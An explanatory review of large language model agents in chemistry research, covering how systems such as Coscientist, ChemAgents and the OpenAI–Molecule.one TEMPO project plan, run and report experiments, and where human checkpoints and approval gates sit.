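# Large language model agents in chemistry research: how they plan, run and report experiments, and where people need to check them

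## What a chemistry agent is and the stages of its work

A chemistry agent is a large language model that works towards a chemical goal in repeated steps, calling software tools or laboratory instruments and reading what they return. Such agents began to appear in 2023, with Coscientist among the first, and different agents now propose experiments, write instructions for robots, interpret measurements and draft reports. Chemists used to do this work themselves, and they caught many mistakes because the person who planned a reaction also looked at the flask and the data. When an agent does some of this work, anyone who wants to trust the result needs to know what the agent did at each stage and how much of it a person saw.

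### Language models, tool calls and agents

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) describes how such a model works. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a fragment of text. The network then calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks an end marker. After the initial training, developers train the model further on instructions and preferred responses so that it answers a request instead of merely continuing it. These models suit chemistry rather well because chemists already write molecules as strings of characters. In the notation SMILES, for example, ethanol is CCO.

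No step in that procedure checks whether a statement is true. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists invented references and plausible but unsupported hypotheses among the faults of current systems. Both read as fluently as the rest of the output.

Tools are a partial remedy. A tool call is a request by the model to a program, database or instrument. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes five steps. The application sends the model a prompt with a description of each available tool. The model responds with the name of a tool and values for its inputs, in a fixed format. The application runs the tool, then sends the output back. The model then either answers or requests another tool.

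The model only produces text, and other software turns that text into action. A laboratory can therefore put a validator in between, which is software that accepts or refuses each proposed action by fixed rules. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* when they let an agent submit samples to a real instrument in Toronto. Their software issued 12 automatic refusals in the first 52 minutes, one of them because the researcher had not yet switched on the agent's permission to act.

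A language model becomes an agent when it calls tools repeatedly. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

### Why long projects overflow the context window

The model retains nothing of the project between calls, so the application has to resend any text the model needs. The context window limits how much text the model can handle at once, and Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages, tool results and the model's own output all count towards the limit. In 2024, Ramos and colleagues put the effective input at a few thousand tokens. Many current Claude models accept a million, and OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model.

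Chemical data can overflow even a large context window. Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, gave an agent a tool that describes a molecule's electronic structure as a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 numbers, about 2.1 million in all. Pasting one grid into the conversation would have taken some 20.8 million tokens, roughly twenty times the window of GPT-6 Astra. They instead stored the grid outside the conversation and gave the model a short label to pass to the next tool. A complete run then averaged 1,234 tokens.

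An oversized file is easy to notice because the request fails with an error. The problem is harder to notice when the context window fills gradually. Accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that reasoning often suffers far below the official limit. Developers work around this by having the model summarise older text and continue from the summary, or write notes to a file and read them back later. Anthropic's engineers warn that an aggressive summary can drop a detail that later proves important. In a chemistry project, that might be a remark on the first day that one bottle of solvent looked cloudy. Liu and colleagues' agent starts each turn by re-reading the laboratory's saved records, so a project can continue after a restart and depends less on what the conversation still holds.

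### What the laboratory measures

A common task for these systems is reaction optimisation, which means finding the catalyst, solvent, temperature, concentration and time that give the most product. Chemists judge the outcome by yield, the amount of product obtained as a percentage of the maximum the starting material could give. Yield differs from conversion, which is the share of the starting material that has reacted, whether or not it formed the desired product.

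High-throughput experimentation speeds up the search by running hundreds or thousands of very small reactions in parallel, in plates with 96, 384 or 1,536 wells (*Factors to Consider for Synthesis in 1536-Well Plates*). The traditional layout is a grid containing every combination of the chosen reagents. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* (Ahlbrecht, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) describes one such laboratory at the drug company Roche, which handles more than 200 chemical transformations and produces about 25,000 reaction outcomes a year. Robots weigh out the solids and software processes the data, but people still design the experiments and interpret the results. The laboratory rarely receives enough material to fill more than two screening plates for one reaction.

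Laboratories often use liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry to find out what a well contains. A stream of solvent pushes a small sample through a packed tube, called the column, and different compounds emerge at different times. A light detector records how strongly each one absorbs, while the mass spectrometer gives the molecules an electric charge and measures their ratio of mass to charge. The output is a trace of peaks against time, with a set of masses for each moment, but no compound names or yields.

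A person or program has to decide which peak is the product and convert its area into an amount. The area depends on both the amount of the compound and how strongly it absorbs light, so measuring a true yield requires a reference, usually a pure sample of the product. Ahlbrecht and colleagues rarely have one, so they rank conditions by a measure based on the product's share of the peak area, which they call inferior to actual yields but adequate for comparing reagents.

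The Toronto experiment shows how much interpretation this can involve. Liu and colleagues tested six oxidant systems, each in four amounts, for turning a simple amine into a dye. Four controls brought the total to 28 wells. Two of the systems used up nearly all the starting material but made far less product than the best one, so a ranking by conversion would have favoured poor conditions. In the weakest wells, an impurity left the column together with the product, and the agent detected it from isotopes. About one carbon atom in ninety is the heavier carbon-13, which produces a small companion peak one mass unit up. The size of that peak gives a rough count of the carbons. The count did not fit the dye's 14 carbons, so the agent reported the product signals in those wells as upper limits. Two other wells gave no usable data. The agent flagged them as possible failed sample transfers, whereas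 a program that did not consider this possibility would have recorded two failed reactions.

### Self-driving laboratories and Bayesian optimisation

Chemists often describe this kind of research as a design-make-test-analyse cycle: choose the experiments, prepare the samples, measure them, interpret the measurements and start again. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. The process is a closed loop because the results guide the next choice. *ChemOS*, a 2020 paper on software for such laboratories, contrasts this closed loop with combinatorial chemistry, in which researchers design the whole campaign (the series of experiments towards one objective) before they run any of it.

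Bayesian optimisation is a common way to choose the next experiment. After each round, a statistical model estimates the likely result μ(*x*) and its uncertainty σ(*x*) for every untried set of conditions *x*. One simple rule is to score each candidate as μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*), where the researcher sets κ, and run the one with the highest score. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 70% for condition A, give or take 2, and 60% for condition B, give or take 15. With κ at 1, the scores are 72 and 75, so the laboratory tries B, about which it knows less. With κ at 0.5, they are 71 and 67.5, so it tries A. The method suits chemistry because each measurement is so expensive. Schilter, Pacheco Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Bayesian optimization and automation to simultaneously optimize reaction conditions and routes*, reached over 80% conversion for four starting materials in 23 experiments,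 about 0.2% of the possible combinations.

A self-driving laboratory can run on an optimiser alone, with no language model, and a language model agent can plan chemical work without using a robot. Projects that combine an agent with a self-driving laboratory need the most care to judge.

### One request through five stages

Suppose a chemist has a reaction with a 30% yield and enough starting material for 48 small trials, and types a request to an agent: find better conditions for this reaction. (The example is invented, and tidier than most real projects.)

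In the planning stage, the agent searches the literature and the laboratory's records, then decides what to vary. Six catalysts, four bases and four solvents make 96 combinations, twice as many as the available material allows. The agent picks 22 of them for the first plate and adds two controls, one with the chemist's current conditions and one with no catalyst. It then passes on a plan that lists the 24 experiments, the quantity to maximise and the total budget.

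Translation turns the plan into instructions that a machine can run. The plan might specify "two equivalents" of base, meaning two molecules of base for each molecule of starting material, but the robot needs a volume and a position. For 10 micromoles of starting material and a base solution of 0.5 moles per litre, the instruction is to move 40 microlitres from a particular bottle into a particular well. The file sent to the robot contains this instruction but not the reasoning behind it. If someone made up the solution at half strength, the robot will still dispense 40 microlitres, which contains half the intended amount of base, and log a success. This is a silent error, a mistake that triggers no warning and leaves the work looking normal.

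During execution, the machines dispense, heat, stir and take samples, and the instrument measures the samples. This stage produces raw data files and a log of times, warnings and failed steps. Analysis then assigns the peaks, calculates how much product each well holds, and returns a table of results to the planning stage, where a Bayesian optimiser or the agent itself selects the remaining 24 experiments.

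Once the material has run out, the agent writes in its report that a new combination raised the yield from 30% to 71%. The reader receives only text at this last hand-off. "Yield" is the right word only if somebody calibrated the peak area. The 71% also may not hold in a flask, since Ahlbrecht and colleagues caution that heat transfer and mixing differ between tiny wells and ordinary glassware. Chemists find out by repeating the reaction by hand, which is called bench-scale validation.

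These stages overlap with the design-make-test-analyse cycle. Planning corresponds to design, and translation and execution together cover making and testing. Reporting has no counterpart in the cycle.

### Laboratory automation before language models

Machines were running chemistry experiments decades before language model agents existed. The simplest follow a fixed script whatever happens, with a person watching. Others work in a closed loop, using their measurements to adjust the experiment. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes a 1982 system that adjusted its solvent mixture to separate compounds better, and a 1988 robot that measured product yields and raised them by changing the reaction time or the quantity of one reagent. In a 2007 example, a control program reduced each measured spectrum to one number, a "dissatisfaction coefficient", and searched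 for the flow rates and temperature that minimized it.

Numerical optimisers of this sort work within limits that people set. A person chooses the variables and their ranges, writes the script that turns each choice into robot movements, decides which number measures success, and writes the paper. The optimiser can pick a poor temperature, but it cannot pick the wrong reaction or describe a result in misleading words. The robot scientist Adam, whose discoveries in yeast genetics were published in 2009, is a partial exception because it formed its own hypotheses, though in formal logic and within one narrow subject. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* reports that manual experiments later confirmed Adam's conclusions.

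A language model can take over all the parts that people used to write: the plan, the script and the report. King observes that this reduces the custom software a laboratory needs but raises the standard of reliability, because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard.

### Where a person has to look

King writes that "every arrow in this loop is a potential failure point" and gives examples of failures at the hand-offs between stages: software compiles a valid design incorrectly for an instrument, a robot issues the intended command but the physical action fails, or a statistical analysis is correct but answers the wrong question. A laboratory can place a checkpoint at any hand-off, where a person or a program examines the work before it continues. If the work cannot proceed until a person agrees, the checkpoint is an approval gate. Checking everything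 would take up most of the time that automation saves. Tobias and Wahab class most present-day self-driving laboratories as needing people only for anomalies, but this arrangement misses silent errors because it relies on something flagging the anomaly.

Evidence that a check works is also harder to find than evidence that someone did it. In Toronto, three organic chemists independently reviewed the agent's identification of the dye and found the data consistent with it, and a pure sample of the compound then confirmed it. The identification is well supported, but because it was correct, the case provides little evidence of how often three chemists would catch a wrong one. At which hand-offs must a person check the agent's work, and what evidence shows that checking helps?

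## How published systems divide planning, execution and reporting

The hand-offs a person could check depend on how a system divides the work. *From Generative Molecular Design to Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes systems ranging from one central model that calls many tools in turn to hierarchies of interacting agents. Coscientist (2023) is close to the single-model design. LLM-RDF (2024) gives separate tasks to separate agents, and ChemAgents (2025) does the same but adds a manager above its agents.

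### Coscientist: one planner and four commands

Four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described the system later named Coscientist. One copy of GPT-4, called the Planner, runs the whole project. A chemist types a request, and the Planner works on it using four commands: GOOGLE, DOCUMENTATION, PYTHON and EXPERIMENT. The result of each command returns to the Planner's conversation as a new message.

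The GOOGLE command goes to a second language model, which writes the search queries, drops any PDFs from the first ten results, reads web pages and composes an answer. The Planner receives only that answer, not the web pages. The search retrieved Wikipedia in roughly half of cases, though journals of two chemical societies were also among the five most frequent sources. DOCUMENTATION finds the relevant sections of the equipment manuals, up to 7,800 tokens at a time. PYTHON runs the Planner's calculations in an isolated environment, without a language model, and returns the output or an error message. EXPERIMENT sends a finished program to a robot or a remote laboratory, or produces written instructions for a person to follow.

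The main laboratory test involved the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, two reactions that join carbon atoms. The researchers supplied a liquid-handling robot with stock solutions, some of which suited only one of the two reactions. The Planner read about the reactions, picked the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The program first used the wrong name for a command to the heating and shaking unit, but the Planner found the correct name in the manual, and the corrected program ran. Gas chromatography with mass spectrometry then detected both expected products. People moved the plates by hand but made no decisions during the run.

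A wrong command name is easy to notice because the robot's software cannot run it, but a mislabelled bottle would have produced no error message. The Planner also picked bromobenzene in some runs and an iodine compound in others, with a plausible reason each time, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

The other laboratory work was simpler. The robot dispensed coloured patterns onto plates. In another exercise, the system used light absorption to identify which of three wells were red, yellow and blue, after a person prompted it to think about how colours absorb light. A remote laboratory also ran a caffeine sample using code the system had written. The results showed that an air bubble had entered the instrument with the sample, which the researchers took as a reason to automate quality control in such laboratories.

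In Coscientist's optimisation test, the model proposed reaction conditions for up to 20 rounds, and a program looked up the yields in published datasets that cover every combination, so no laboratory work was needed. The model did better than a standard Bayesian optimiser on the Suzuki dataset, although the researchers could not tell whether GPT-4's training data included it. The safety tests also involved no physical experiments. Coscientist's physical experiments were therefore limited to two coupling reactions, one chromatography run and some exercises with dyes. *Materials science in the era of large language models*, a perspective article, calls the system promising "despite the need for manual intervention to execute the experiment".

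The Planner had no command for writing a report. The researchers wrote up the work themselves and used GPT-4 to correct grammar and typing errors in the preprint.

### LLM-RDF: an agent for each task

Coscientist's Planner has to keep the chemistry, the robot's manual and the error messages in one conversation. LLM-RDF, the LLM-based reaction development framework (Ruan and colleagues, 2024), divides the work among six agents. They search the literature, design experiments, run the hardware, analyse spectra, give instructions for separating the product, and interpret the results (Li, Liu and colleagues, *Molecular LLM Agents*, 2026).

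*Autonomous laboratories in China* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLM-RDF was tested on a reaction that uses oxygen to turn alcohols into aldehydes. LLM-RDF used the measured yields to choose which conditions to try next, whereas Coscientist's coupling experiment ended once the products had formed.

Dividing the work among agents gives a reviewer more to inspect, because the literature findings, the plan, the robot's instructions and the reading of each spectrum are separate outputs. But each agent depends on other agents' work. If the spectrum agent picks the wrong peak, the agent that interprets the results receives an incorrect yield that looks normal.

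Neither review gives the number of reactions or lists the manual steps, so a reader cannot tell how much a chemist did between one agent's output and the next agent's start, or whether anyone looked at the spectra.

### ChemAgents: a manager and four specialists

In ChemAgents, which Song and colleagues published in 2025, a Task Manager agent takes requests from researchers and directs four specialist agents, according to the preprint, *A multi-agent-driven robotic AI chemist enabling autonomous chemical research on demand* (2024). The Literature Reader searches a database of papers, the Experiment Designer draws on a library of protocols, the Computation Performer has a library of prediction models, and the Robot Operator controls the automated laboratory. The specialists take instructions as text and return results that a person can read, at least until the Robot Operator turns a protocol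 into robot code.

The preprint reports six experimental tasks, from straightforward syntheses to the search for a new catalyst. Some of the numbers come from *化学研究全自动化！昇思助力中科大团队打造多智能体驱动的机器人AI化学家* (2025), a Chinese-language article by MindSpore, which has an interest in the result because its software framework ran the language model. The article reports that the robots made six metal oxides whose X-ray patterns closely matched reference data, and that they used light to remove halogen atoms from an organic compound, with nearly complete conversion after 24 hours.

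In the catalyst search, the Literature Reader identified five common metals: cobalt, nickel, iron, manganese and copper. The Experiment Designer and the Robot Operator then produced 100 catalysts with these metals in different proportions. The Computation Performer used those results, with Bayesian optimisation and a pre-trained model, to find a better composition. MindSpore reports that this composition needed a markedly lower overpotential, the extra voltage required to drive a reaction, than the randomly chosen mixtures. That comparison reveals little about the agents, because an optimiser with 100 measurements should beat random mixing whether or not a language model directs it.

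The research group also had much of the system before it added language models. *Autonomous laboratories in China*, which shares some authors with ChemAgents, describes an earlier laboratory with a module for reading the literature, a mobile robot and a "computational brain". That laboratory made catalysts from Martian meteorites without human involvement. It chose among more than three million compositions using a model trained on nearly 30,000 calculated and 243 experimental results. ChemAgents appears to add mainly flexibility, because researchers can ask for quite different experiments in ordinary language.

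The preprint says that ChemAgents works with "minimal human intervention". That phrase doesn't specify who refilled the dispensers or whether anyone read a protocol before the robots started. The preprint gives the model as Llama-3-70B, but MindSpore gives it as Llama-3.1-70B, so anyone repeating the work would also have to determine which to use.

Several of the same researchers have since built a system with more supervision, AIChemist-Alpha, described in *Supervised multi-agent discovery of high-entropy layered double hydroxides* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It separates coordination, validation and execution. It records its decisions so they can be traced, converts raw electrical measurements into validated summaries before acting on them, and applies supervised safety gates according to how risky an action is. The system found a five-metal catalyst that turned ethanol into acetate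 with over 97% selectivity.

### One agent or several

A single agent with enough tools can both plan and run syntheses. ChemCrow, the system in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, is one agent with 18 tools. It planned and ran the syntheses of an insect repellent and three known catalysts on IBM's remote robotic platform, and all four gave the intended compounds. According to the paper, a person could probably have obtained the same result by using the same tools individually. *ChatGPT Research Group for Optimizing the Crystallinity of MOFs and COFs* instead divided a project on porous crystalline materials among seven GPT-4 assistants, with tasks ranging from reviewing literature to interpreting data.

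Developers first split the work among specialist agents partly because context windows were small. An agent that runs the robot does not need forty papers in its context. Larger windows have since weakened this argument, though long conversations still reduce accuracy somewhat. *Molecular LLM Agents* also argues for specialists because a single controller may struggle to keep track of everything.

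Splitting can also save money, but less than it first appears. Suppose a project takes 40 model calls and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. Because the application resends the conversation every time, a single agent reads 1,000 tokens on the first call and 40,000 on the last, or 820,000 in all. Four agents making ten calls each would read 220,000 between them. However, each agent needs a briefing on the project. If the briefing is 10,000 tokens long and goes out with every call, the total rises to 620,000, and at 15,000 tokens the saving is gone. (This ignores a manager's own calls and any discount for repeated text.)

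Specialist agents can also run on cheaper models. Boiko and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 could handle Coscientist's web searches much faster than GPT-4 with no appreciable loss of quality. In later tests of synthesis planning, however, the GPT-3.5 version did worse, mainly because it failed to follow formatting instructions. Using a cheaper model for one agent can therefore cause problems for any agent that has to read its output.

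Each additional agent also adds hand-offs. When a manager consults five specialists once each, ten messages pass between them. If we assume, for illustration, that 2% of messages lose an important detail and that the losses are independent, about 18% of projects lose at least one such detail (1 − 0.98¹⁰). *Molecular LLM Agents* describes such losses in chemistry, where converting a molecule from one format to another can remove information about its three-dimensional arrangement, its charge or the conditions of a measurement. The next tool may then run normally on a different molecule. A single agent that moves between tools faces the same conversions, so splitting the work adds to the problem but is not its only source.

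Dividing work among several agents can make it easier to trace. If a system has a supervisor and named specialists, and the laboratory keeps their messages, an investigator can attribute a bad decision to a particular agent, tool or person. The laboratory can also give each agent different permissions, so that only one can start an instrument. A single agent leaves one continuous log, which is simpler to follow but mixes searches, calculations and robot commands.

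Developers sometimes add agents to criticise the others' work. *Molecular LLM Agents* warns that debate among agents helps only if they bring different evidence, tools or objectives, and that it can otherwise amplify errors they share. Agents that run on the same model may well have the same gaps in their knowledge of chemistry.

The available tests do not show whether one agent or several works better. *Molecular LLM Agents* compares results from 12 benchmarks, mostly in computational chemistry and scientific programming. In one, an agent with organised sets of skills reached 81.1% accuracy, while ordinary agents reached 51.4%. In another, a version with other tools scored 21.0%, while the basic version scored 28.6%. In a third, the ranking of two agent designs depended on the underlying model and the task. None of these tests compares one agent with several on the same laboratory project.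 Developers keep building systems with several agents, including AgentChemist, a 2026 robotic platform tested on titrations.

### An autonomy scale based on feedback

The number of agents reveals little about how much a system does without people. A group of six might need permission for every step, while a single agent completes a small experiment alone. *Molecular LLM Agents*, published in August 2026, therefore classifies systems by the widest feedback loop they complete without a compulsory human decision:

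- **L1:** the agent gives advice or follows a fixed workflow, and its results do not change any important later decision.
- **L2:** the agent uses computed evidence to change a candidate molecule, a plan, a choice of tool or the decision to stop.
- **L3:** the agent designs or adapts a physical experiment, has it carried out, and uses what happened to recover from a fault, interpret the result or decide that the work is complete.
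- **L4:** the agent chooses and pursues new scientific questions on the basis of evidence it has accumulated.

The paper calls a system "iterative L3" if a measurement also determines the next physical experiment. None of the 58 papers it surveyed reached L4.

A system's score on the scale is *L* = 1 + *C*(computational) + *C*(physical) + *C*(agenda). Each *C* is 1 if the system completes that loop without a mandatory human check, and 0 otherwise. A system can score on a wider loop only if it scores on the narrower ones. Coscientist gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. AutoLabs, which writes instructions for laboratory hardware, gets 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, because a person must verify the instructions before an instrument runs them.

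A gate is mandatory if the ordinary work cannot continue without it. Monitoring, reviewing the work afterwards, stopping it in an emergency and setting limits at the start do not count. For example, if a chemist has to approve each of 40 routine experiments before it starts, the system is classed as L2, even if the chemist approves all 40. The same agent running the same experiments can qualify for L3 if the chemist only watches a screen and can press a stop button.

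A higher autonomy level does not prove better science, since a laboratory could raise its level by removing its most useful check. *Molecular LLM Agents* treats autonomy and competence separately and recommends approval gates for safety. It also proposes reporting the number of mandatory gates as a fraction of important decisions. With 50 such decisions, one gate gives 0.02 and 25 gates give 0.5, yet both systems could have the same level. AIChemist-Alpha's level would depend on whether its safety gates stop routine experiments or only unusually risky ones.

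Reliability is harder to fit into these levels. The paper suggests rating a system in a given field at the highest level it reaches in some minimum share of its attempts. If the laboratory sets that share at 90%, an agent that completes an L3 experiment in seven out of ten attempts does not qualify as L3. However, the paper's own table rates each system by the strongest loop it has demonstrated, for which a single success can be enough.

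Coscientist's L3 rating is based on two demonstrations, the colour exercise and the corrected robot program. In the colour exercise, a person gave a hint, which looks like help with a decision. In the coupling experiment, people carried plates. The work could not continue without this, but the formula counts only gates where a person decides something. Two laboratories at L3 may therefore need very different amounts of human labour.

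ORGANA, a robotic assistant, is also hard to classify. According to *Agentic AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), it discusses goals with chemists, then carries out solubility screening, pH measurement, recrystallisation and electrochemical tests. *Molecular LLM Agents* rates ORGANA L3 but also lists approvals among the tasks ORGANA leaves to experts. Both can be true only if the approvals are optional or come before the experimental loop begins. ChemCrow is at L2 despite its four physical syntheses, presumably because L3 requires the agent to use the physical result.

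| System | Stages automated | Human steps | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | Planning, translation and most of execution; analysis in the colour exercise | Supplied solutions, moved plates, gave one hint, wrote the report | L3 |
| LLM-RDF | Planning, translation, execution and analysis | Not listed in either review | L3, iterative |
| ChemAgents | Planning, translation, execution and analysis | Set the tasks; other intervention "minimal" but not itemised | L3, iterative |
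| ORGANA | Planning, execution, analysis and reporting | Set goals and preferences, gave approvals, made final judgements | L3 |
| ChemCrow | Planning, translation and execution on a remote robot | Made the request | L2 |
| AutoLabs | Translation, with self-correction | Verified instructions before execution | L2 |

Reporting is the stage that these systems automate least. ORGANA produces reports, but none of Coscientist's commands, LLM-RDF's six jobs or ChemAgents' four specialist roles is for writing one. LLM-RDF comes closest of the three, with an agent that interprets results. No level of the scale requires a system to write a report, so an L3 rating doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote up the result.

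## Choosing what to test

An agent usually plans by reading the literature, proposing experiments, ranking the proposals and selecting some to run. A language model can write far more proposals than any laboratory can test, so developers often have the model score them too, on criteria such as novelty and practicality. If the selection is poor, the project will produce little new knowledge even if every later stage works correctly.

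OpenAI and the company Molecule.one have published an unusually full account of one such selection, made during a project that ran from March to June 2026.

### The OpenAI and Molecule.one project

The project concerned Chan–Lam coupling, in which copper helps join a nitrogen atom in one molecule to a carbon ring in another. Medicinal chemists value the reaction because it works under mild conditions, but it works badly for primary sulfonamides, a class of compounds useful in making medicines. This is partly because the other ingredient, a boronic acid, tends to break down before it can react. Strambeanu, Leonard, Doyle and their co-authors (2025) had already studied the problem in 3,904 small-scale reactions and found that the best conditions varied greatly from one molecule to the next.

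OpenAI and Molecule.one connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry agent, which directs an automated laboratory. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) dates the first prompt to 4 March. Scientists asked GPT-5.4 whether a general strategy could improve a given class of reaction. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists read the small group at the top and chose four to test. Maria turned each plan into laboratory instructions, ran the reactions, analysed the raw data and returned the results to GPT-5.4, which proposed a second round.

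The most successful proposal, OAI-M1-03, was to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO to the sulfonamide reaction. Chemists already used TEMPO with copper to oxidise alcohols and as a probe for radical reactions.

### How TEMPO got into the plan

The model reached that proposal indirectly. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* divides the process into three phases, with advice from chemists in between. The document is a tidied summary, as its title indicates, not the model's raw output, and it covers only one of thousands of proposals.

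GPT-5.4 began with greener solvents, then turned to whether boric acid could promote the reaction. It initially set sulfonamides aside because their products seemed hard to identify, and planned to use ordinary amines instead. It returned to sulfonamides when it found that methods similar to its amine plan already existed. The chemists told it to keep the sulfonamides and explore different reaction conditions.

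In the second phase, GPT-5.4 drafted plans around copper salts, bases, oxidants and molecules that bind to copper or boron. Several of these plans included TEMPO as a diagnostic, because seeing whether it helped or hurt might reveal something about the mechanism. The last plan of the phase included six oxidants, but not TEMPO. When the chemists then asked the model to keep the plan's structure and refine the details, GPT-5.4 dropped two oxidants that were awkward to use in tiny wells and added TEMPO back.

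TEMPO, the additive the project became known for, was therefore a late substitution. GPT-5.4 had predicted that two other mild oxidants, NMO and benzoquinone, would help. In the laboratory, NMO did about as well as no oxidant, and benzoquinone made the yield much worse. The conditions had changed by then, so this is not a strict test of the prediction. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, Molecule.one's project lead, posting as sjastrzebski, thinks the model would probably have given up on TEMPO if fewer experiments had been available. If so, being able to test thousands of doubtful ideas mattered more than how they were ranked.

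The laboratory experiments differed somewhat from the written plan. GPT-5.4's final version had 500 pairs of starting materials under 10 conditions, or 5,000 reactions, while the first round used 96 pairs under 53 conditions, or 5,088 reactions. The plan also aimed to use very little copper, but the best conditions turned out to need far more. OpenAI describes the human corrections as slight, so most of the redesign presumably came from Maria, which generated the experimental grids.

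The chemists' largest correction was to rule out the solvent DMSO, which they feared would react with the stronger oxidants. GPT-5.4 had dropped hydrogen peroxide from the plan partly because peroxide can oxidise DMSO, but it kept DMSO as the main solvent for the other oxidants. Nobody ran the uncorrected plan, so it is unclear how much damage the solvent would have done.

### What 10,080 reactions found

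*TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, a separate paper by Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, reports the results. The 96 pairs combined 12 sulfonamides with 8 boronic acids. The first round compared ten oxidants. With the amount of copper held constant, TEMPO raised the mean yield from 12.2% to 19.6%, and the share of reactions above 30% yield from 9.9% to 26.6%. No other oxidant produced a significant improvement.

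A second round of 4,992 reactions varied the amounts of TEMPO and copper, among other things. The mean yield was 25.2% under the best conditions, compared with 16.6% without an oxidant, and the share of reactions with yields above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. A much cheaper compound related to TEMPO worked about as well.

A mean yield of 25% is still low, and most reactions stayed below 30%. But a chemist making a set of possible drugs often needs only enough of each to test, so more than doubling the number of usable reactions helps in practice.

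OpenAI also reports that yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids (seven of eight) and 83% of the sulfonamides (ten of twelve), so both percentages come from small samples.

The yields are estimates, because the software corrected each peak area using a calculated value for how strongly the product absorbs light instead of calibrating with a pure sample. An error in that value would affect the same product equally with and without TEMPO, so the comparison is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. The highest yield among the 52 conditions may also be overstated, because the top result of many tests is usually partly due to luck. But yields generally rose with the amount of TEMPO across most levels of copper, and luck would not easily produce that pattern.

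GPT-5.4 may have been wrong about why the additive it proposed, TEMPO, works. It hypothesized that air regenerates the copper catalyst too slowly and that a mild oxidant would speed this up. But the main breakdown products fell from 37.3% to 30.2%, which suggests that TEMPO also protects the boronic acid. Rzymkowski and colleagues leave the mechanism open. The project lead, who is generally enthusiastic about the model, calls some of its chemical reasoning unclear or simplistic.

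### Repeating the result by hand

Chemists then repeated 14 pairs by hand at bench scale. These pairs come from two rather different tests. Eleven gave more product with TEMPO, and eight of those gave more than twice as much.

For the first four, Rzymkowski and colleagues chose pairs that had already given relatively high yields with TEMPO in the screen, which favours a positive result. But they ran the comparison reactions with the amount of copper that had worked best without TEMPO, which made the control fair. Yields rose for three pairs, from 10% to 33%, 27% to 59% and 36% to 99%, and fell for the fourth, from 49% to 42%.

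The other ten pairs are better evidence, because nine of the ten boronic acids had not been in the screen. Eight pairs improved, one hardly changed, and one lost about three-quarters of its product. If TEMPO had no effect and each pair were equally likely to improve or not, eight or more of the ten would improve about 5.5% of the time. The size of several gains makes chance an even less likely explanation. The tests used only two sulfonamides, so they are better evidence about the range of boronic acids than about the range of sulfonamides.

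Four outside chemists reviewed the manuscript, and OpenAI reports that they supported its novelty. They are presumably the four people thanked in the paper for comments: Timothy Cernak, Mikołaj Chromiński, Abigail Doyle and Patrick Lam. Doyle led the earlier study of 3,904 reactions, and the reaction is partly named after Lam. These reviewers are highly qualified, but they commented on the manuscript and did not repeat the experiments.

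No independent laboratory appears to have published a replication by early December 2026. The companies have released their protocols and bench results, so another group could try the reaction. According to *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026), Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, said there was no plan to release the raw screening data, so outsiders can't check how the software converted 10,080 sets of peaks into yields. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* describes a second project that Molecule.one has since completed in 31 days, but that project concerns a different reaction and comes from the same company, so it does not replicate the first.

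### What people decided

OpenAI calls the work near-autonomous, and not fully autonomous, because chemists made important decisions throughout. Its own account, the rewritten reasoning, the paper and Byrski's comments to Buntz together give this list:

| Point in the project | What people decided or did |
|---|---|
| Before any proposals | Chose the broad aim; wrote the prompts for generating and grading proposals |
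| After phase 1 | Chose which proposals to continue; kept the sulfonamides and asked for new conditions |
| After phase 2 | Chose which proposals to continue; kept the plan's structure and asked for refinements |
| Selection | Picked four proposals from the highest-ranked group |
| Before the experiments | Corrected details, chiefly the solvent; gave the final approval |
| During the experiments | Prepared reagents and consumables; helped with basic laboratory operations |
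| After the screens | Chose 14 pairs and repeated them by hand |
| Publication | Wrote the manuscript; consulted outside chemists |

GPT-5.4 chose sulfonamides and came up with the oxidant hypothesis and the proposal for the second round. A chemist who made these contributions would expect to be an author. But the experiments needed approval before they could start, and that mandatory gate would probably put the project at L2 on the autonomy scale in *Molecular LLM Agents*, the same level as ChemCrow.

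Shorter descriptions leave much of this out. *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, on Molecule.one's website, credits GPT-5.4 and Maria with picking the research area, generating and rating the proposals, and running the experiments. It doesn't mention the chemists who chose among the proposals. The scientific paper, by contrast, never mentions GPT-5.4 and introduces the TEMPO hypothesis as a question that the human authors asked.

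### Was it the model or the chemists?

OpenAI describes three of the four proposals that chemists selected as successful in Maria's laboratory and one, OAI-M1-01, as disproven. It had not finished analysing the other three proposals when it published. Three out of four is a good record for new ideas in chemistry, but with so few trials the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

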